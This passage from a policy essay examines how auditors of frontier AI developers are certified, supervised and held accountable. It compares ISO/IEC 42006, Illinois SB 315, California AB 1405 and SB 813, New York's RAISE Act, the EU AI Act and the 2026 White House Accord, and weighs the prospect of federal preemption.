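The most developed scheme is ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025. It sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, which are companies' procedures for controlling the risks of their AI. A company seeking certification must meet a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and it chooses and pays the certifier. Anthropic announced a 42001 certificate in January 2025. The certificate shows that a company has these procedures, but a company with good procedures can still release a dangerous model.

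National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, decide whether a certifier meets ISO/IEC 42006. Under the general rules for accreditation, they read some of its files, watch some of its auditors at work, and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. A file reviewer can ask why an auditor closed a finding, so file review tests past judgements to some extent. But auditors know when someone is watching them, and the accreditation body doesn't normally repeat the audit.

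Individual auditors face less scrutiny when they renew their credentials. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, introduced its Advanced in AI Audit credential in 2025. Candidates must hold a recognised audit qualification and pass an exam. They then keep the credential through continuing education. ISACA can withdraw it for breaches of its code of ethics but doesn't routinely re-examine holders' audits, so an auditor who regularly softened her reports could keep her credential for decades if nobody complained.

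In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government planned to build a profession first, with a group of experts and industry bodies writing a voluntary code of ethics and defining the skills that AI assurance requires. Certification or registration of individuals could follow, but the roadmap set no schedule for retesting them.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recommended an oversight board for AI auditors, drawing on examples including financial audit. Under plans for licensed verifiers, a government body would have a similar role and could withdraw licences.

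| Scheme | Does it test past judgements? | How often? | Who can revoke? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 accreditation | Partly, through file samples and watched audits | Some assessment at least every two years, in a cycle of up to five | The national accreditation body |
| ISACA's AI audit credential | No, only knowledge | One exam, then yearly continuing education | ISACA |
| UK assurance profession | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
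| Oversight board or licensing body | It could, if the law lets it reopen audits | Undecided in the general proposals | The board or licensing body |

The PCAOB won't fill the gap, because its legal mandate covers audits of companies' accounts and not the safety of AI models. That mandate also applies to the Super Intelligence Unit the PCAOB created in November 2026, one of five new enforcement units listed in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

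A supervisor that copied the PCAOB's method would need the same non-public evidence as the original auditors, including saved copies of models and logs from each test. Without that evidence, the supervisor could check only whether an auditor's paperwork was complete.

### Who audits the supervisor?

A supervisor can be captured in the same ways as an auditor. Some PCAOB employees wanted jobs at the firms they inspected, and the board needs the SEC to approve its budget. Adding another body to oversee the supervisor moves the problem up a level, because that body also has a budget and answers to politicians.

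Europe's joint assessments are a better answer because they bring in outsiders at the same level as the national authority. An authority that had gone easy on a local certifier had to work beside experts from countries with no stake in that certifier. The assessments exposed weaknesses in some of the authorities, and at least one country quickly strengthened its own. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, but each has some reason to be gentle, because the body it criticises this year may send an evaluator next year.

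For AI, the British and American government institutes could each review a sample of the other's decisions about auditors. They already work with some of the same developers. But both governments may be unwilling to let foreigners see their most sensitive findings, and both may want to protect the same companies.

A national audit office could also test the supervisor directly by slipping a few altered audit files into its workload, each with a serious finding that the auditor had toned down, and counting how many the inspectors noticed. Accidents, such as the ruptured implants in PIP's case, provide another check that the supervisor can't control, but they come too late to protect the first victims.

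Publication makes all of this easier. Kramer could question the fall in deficiency rates only because the law makes the PCAOB publish a report on every inspection, a requirement he says is unique among American regulators that inspect firms. He couldn't settle the question because the drafts of those reports are secret. In Europe, Medtech Insight's *How Much Notified Body Joint Assessments Information Is Legally Available?* explains that the Court of Justice has opened parts of a joint assessment report to the public while still protecting certifiers' commercial interests. A supervisor of AI auditors could publish how many serious findings it made about each auditor, and how many it dropped or softened after the auditor objected, without revealing anything about a developer's models.

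Someone must also have the power to dismiss the supervisor's leaders, but that power is dangerous because a government could use it to replace a strict board as easily as a captured one. Long, staggered terms and a rule against dismissal without cause would make it harder to replace a whole board at once, but they would also keep a bad board in place for longer.

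## What do the AI audit rules of 2025 and 2026 require?

An Illinois law passed in 2026 is the only one that will require frontier developers to commission an independent safety audit every year, starting in 2028. California will require auditors to register but won't require developers to hire them, New York left audits out of its law, and the European Union relies mostly on a voluntary code for frontier models. None of these rules limits how many years an auditor can work for the same developer or prevents an auditor from taking a job with the developer as soon as an audit ends.

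### Who has to be audited

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, such a company must hire a third party every year to audit it. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

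The Act limits the audit to the requirements of one section, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses internally. It also requires a public report with each new model and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to tell the state about serious safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the compulsory audit doesn't directly cover it.

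The developer writes the framework, so the auditor mainly checks whether the developer kept its own promises. Suppose Marlow, the invented developer, promises to review its internal monitoring once a year and does so. An auditor could truthfully report that Marlow complied even if the monitoring misses a tenth of what its AI agents do. The auditor must also assess Marlow's internal controls in detail, so a strict auditor has some room to criticise a weak plan.

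New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 without an audit requirement, although the bill originally had one. Lawmakers replaced much of the text with provisions from California's 2025 law on frontier AI (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The Act has sections on transparency, reporting and disclosure by large developers, but none on audits (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

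California's 2025 law doesn't require audits either, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates people who audit AI for compliance with state law, and SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as independent verification organisations, the licensed verifiers discussed earlier. But SB 813 states that it doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit.

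The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses notified bodies, the kind of private certifier that Europe also uses for medical devices. They assess some high-risk systems, including some for facial recognition, before they go on sale, and periodically audit the maker afterwards. They don't certify frontier models as such. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

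Companies that develop frontier models can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. Signatories promise to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. A developer can skip these tests if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception is understandable when there are so few evaluators, but it lets a shortage of auditors excuse the developer. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

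In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, a signatory that hires a weak auditor, or none, breaks its commitment without breaking the law.

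### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must be audited, and how often | Who picks and pays the auditor | Limits on tenure and job moves | Entry and removal of auditors | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | The developer | None | No registration and no procedure for removal | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Whoever orders the audit | No job talks during an audit; 12 months before auditing a former employer | Compulsory registration without an exam; a state agency can remove auditors | Signed; registration compulsory from 2029 |
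| California SB 813 | Nobody | Usually the company being assessed | None in the statute | Optional designation, which a state agency can suspend or end | Signed; criteria and procedures due by January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Takes effect January 2027; state office can write rules |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Makers of some high-risk systems, before sale and periodically afterwards | Usually the maker | None | A national authority designates them and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation | Rules for certifiers in force; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
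| EU code of practice | Signatories' riskiest models, normally before release, with exceptions | The developer | None | No register | In effect for signatories |
| White House Accord | Six companies, by promise | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Signed September 2026; not legally enforceable |

Illinois requires audits but has no way to admit or remove auditors, while California can remove auditors but doesn't require frontier audits. California's AB 1405 probably won't apply to the Illinois audits, because it covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law and has auditors state which California laws they work under. It may not apply to a test of whether a model can write attack code either, because that test measures what the model can do, not whether the company has the controls the law requires.

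### Developers still choose their auditors

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the audit's results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. SB 813 also bans payment that depends on results but lets verifiers charge the company they assess "reasonable market rates". Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system can normally choose any notified body qualified for the work. A public authority acts as the notified body for certain systems that police and immigration authorities use.

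Under these rules, auditors still depend on the companies they audit for renewed contracts. If Marlow replaced its auditor Tarn after a harsh report, the Illinois law wouldn't require it to explain the change or tell the state which other firms it considered. The law therefore keeps the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat before the experiment there.

The Illinois law also doesn't define "financial interest". Shares the audit firm owns in the developer would presumably count. For members of the audit team, the Act requires only that the report describe their conflicts of interest and the firm's procedures for managing them, so a tester who owns shares in Marlow might still be able to work on the audit.

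It is also unclear whether accepting free computing from a developer compromises a verifier's independence. Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency must consider whether a verifier has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) connects the bill to the free API credits that OpenAI gave METR for the Hugging Face investigation. An evaluator that can't do its analysis without such credits is arguably dependent on the developer. The agency could settle this by requiring developers to provide a fixed amount of computing to any designated verifier, though the statute doesn't require it to do so.

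Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. The Commission can also demand access to the model. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web, and the Commission may be able to use them for these evaluations. But the Commission can decide when to use this investigative power, so a developer could go years without such an evaluation.

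### What the auditor sees and what the state sees

The Illinois law improves auditors' access to information. Evaluators today mostly have to ask developers for materials, but the law requires a developer to give its auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes.

But the text refers to materials and doesn't mention interviews or direct testing of models. Because auditors have to follow good auditing practice, a judge might decide that an auditor who needs to run a model is entitled to do so. Marlow could also argue that its own test results are enough. The Act doesn't specify who settles such a disagreement, and Tarn would risk its relationship with Marlow by pursuing one.

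The developer can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and can restrict taking notes, making copies and removing or keeping materials. There are good security reasons for these rules, but applied strictly they would leave almost nothing for a second auditor to check. If Tarn reports that a monitoring gap is minor but has no copy of the logs, a later investigator would have to ask Marlow for the logs to tell whether that judgement was reasonable.

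Tarn delivers its report to Marlow, not to the state. Within 30 days, Marlow must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Marlow can cut whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns permit. The two authorities can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets Marlow redact the copy they receive too. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports held by the authorities from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some. But the Act doesn't give the state a clear right to them.

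AB 1405 has stronger record-keeping rules. A registered auditor must keep its report and the evidence behind the results for ten years, and the report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's access. These rules would let an investigator reopen an old audit, and they make it harder for a developer to benefit quietly from withholding evidence. But the auditor only has to give the report to the company it audited, and nobody has to publish it.

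### Jobs after the audit

AB 1405 is the only one of these rules with a waiting period, and it covers only moves from developer to auditor. A developer's former employee must wait 12 months before auditing work for which they had material responsibility. An auditor can't seek, discuss or accept a job with the developer during the audit, but can do so as soon as it ends.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The signed law has no such wait, so a tester who finishes auditing Marlow on 30 June 2029 can start work there on 1 July instead of the following summer. The ban on job talks during the audit doesn't stop her from hoping for a job afterwards.

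The signed law still restricts people moving from developers into auditing, but it drops the year-long ban on auditors moving to developers. Dropping the ban makes auditors easier to recruit, but the restriction that remains also reduces the supply of auditors, and the ban would have made them less influenced by the prospect of a job with a developer. The agency can add professional standards for registered auditors, so it may be able to restore a cooling-off period by regulation.

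None of the rules requires rotation either. Illinois could at least measure how long auditors stay with the same company, because every report must name the people who worked on it. After a few years, a journalist could see whether the same testers had examined Marlow every time, unless Marlow had redacted their names.

### Registered but not tested

From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit covered by AB 1405 must be on California's register. An applicant pays a yearly fee and provides contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and a procedure that lists the standards it applies. There is no exam, and nobody has to inspect the applicant's previous audits. The agency that runs the register must state on its website that registration isn't an endorsement.

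The auditor must make sure its team has enough skill for each job, but it makes that judgment itself. Accountants and accounting firms with a California licence or permit count as meeting the rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's standards. Those standards restrict financial ties to clients and are more developed than anything in AI auditing, but following them doesn't show that an accountant can judge whether a safeguard against biological misuse works.

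Designation under SB 813 could be a more serious test. An applicant will have to show its qualifications and explain its methods, and the agency must consider the applicant's technical staff and conflicts of interest. But the agency hasn't written the criteria yet. Its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts, so developers will help decide who is fit to assess them. Their knowledge will be useful, particularly on what access a test requires, but they also have reason to oppose criteria that would produce tougher auditors.

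In an early draft of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), designations lasted three years and could then be renewed. The signed version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets no expiry date for designations. Verifiers must file a yearly report on their methods and on changes in their funding or conflict-of-interest policies, but nobody has to re-examine their work before they can continue. The agency could still require re-examination when it writes its procedures.

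Illinois doesn't test auditors. It requires them to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people who understand frontier safety, but leaves the developer to judge whether they have it. The timing makes the mismatch worse, because the first Illinois audits can begin in January 2028, just when California's criteria are due and a year before California's register becomes compulsory.

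The EU AI Act has the most thorough rules on who can become an auditor. Notified bodies, which certify AI systems under the Act, must be independent of the system's maker and its competitors, and can't do consultancy work that might compromise their judgement. National authorities assess them, can demand their files, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw their designation. The Commission can investigate doubts about their competence. Certificates expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, but renewal requires a review of the AI system, not of the notified body. The rules for notified bodies don't protect audits of frontier models unless the EU extends them to the evaluators named in its code of practice.

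### What a dishonest auditor risks

In Illinois, a dishonest auditor risks almost nothing under the Act itself, because its penalties apply to developers. A large developer that fails to commission an audit, breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which the law starts to apply to a company, and only the attorney general can sue.

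The attorney general might argue that a sham audit doesn't count, and fine the developer for not having been audited. This would give Marlow a reason to avoid an audit firm known to be careless, but it wouldn't punish the firm. Ordinary fraud or negligence laws might punish it, if someone could prove what the auditor knew.

California can remove a registered auditor for breaking the rules and refer it to the attorney general, but AB 1405 sets no fine for auditors. The agency can investigate when someone reports misconduct. It must then give the auditor notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest its removal. Complaints about accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy.

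The threat of removal works only if misconduct comes to light often enough. In the earlier example, Tarn could expect $900,000 more in revenue from a mild report than from a severe one. If removal would cost Tarn $5 million in future revenue, strictness would pay better only if Tarn expected leniency to carry more than an 18 per cent chance of removal. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to recheck a sample of audits, so that chance depends on complaints. Marlow won't complain about leniency, but Tarn's staff might, and AB 1405 forbids Tarn to silence or punish employees who report it to the state.

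An amendment to Illinois's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report a violation of the AI Act in good faith, whoever their employer is. A tester at Tarn who revealed that Marlow had broken its framework would therefore seem to be protected from Tarn as well as from Marlow. A tester who revealed only that Tarn had softened a report might not be protected, because the Act doesn't clearly forbid softening a report.

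The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that sets fines for the auditor. A notified body that breaks its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A firm of Tarn's size with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €300,000, which is much less than the gain from a mild report in the example. Losing its designation would probably hurt it more than the fine.

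### What supporters and critics say

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. According to MeriTalk, the governor's office called it the strongest AI accountability framework in the country. It is probably the strongest American law on AI audits, though there is currently no comparable one.

In California, Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, argued that the public needs more oversight of AI as people learn about its possible risks to humanity (CIO Dive). At a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition compared registered AI auditors to the accountants whose work lets businesses trust one another's financial statements (summarised by Citizen Portal). Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported both bills as a lasting framework for safety and accountability.

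The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 at the same hearing. Its representative called the bill premature, saying that AI auditing lacks objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors. She warned that a register without clear standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust. The signed text partly supports her point, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Illinois has the same problem because it requires "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase familiar from accounting, while frontier safety has few standards that most auditors accept.

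The lack of standards is a reason to write some, as well as a reason to wait. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for AI audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The signed law gives the Government Operations Agency the lighter task of considering existing standards when it decides who qualifies as a verifier.

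OpenAI and Anthropic backed the California bills, which impose few requirements on developers and don't make them buy an audit. Under SB 813, if someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. An early draft would have had courts presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. Dropping that presumption was an improvement because it made a lenient certificate less valuable to developers. The companies may also sincerely want common standards, but we can't infer much from their support for voluntary verification about whether they would accept an auditor they hadn't chosen.

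### Could federal law override the states?

By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules, but President Trump had tried to weaken them without legislation. His December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement arguing that federal rules already displace some conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

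The White House also asked Congress to act, arguing in a March 2026 framework that states shouldn't regulate how companies develop AI (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, warned that 50 different sets of rules would stifle innovation.

The FRONTIER Act is a bigger threat to the Illinois audits because one section would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. Illinois adopted its law in 2026, but the audits start in 2028, so lawyers could argue about whether the obligation is new. California's bills look safer because AB 1405 regulates auditors and SB 813 is optional for developers.

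Losing the Illinois law might not weaken audits if a stricter federal law replaced it. The same sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft in June that would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that ignored the rule for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But the audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

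In November, Trahan proposed that federal law override only state laws that are less protective, but it may be hard to tell which laws those are. For example, a federal law might license auditors, which Illinois doesn't, but let developers keep more of the audit report secret. The Illinois law partly addresses this problem. It lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has designated, but only if that law requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own.

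Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November's elections, but it isn't yet clear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). At a panel on 1 December, a technology industry representative called for one consistent national approach, while Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year freeze on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If such a freeze began in early 2027 and covered the Illinois law, it would cancel that state's first two years of audits.
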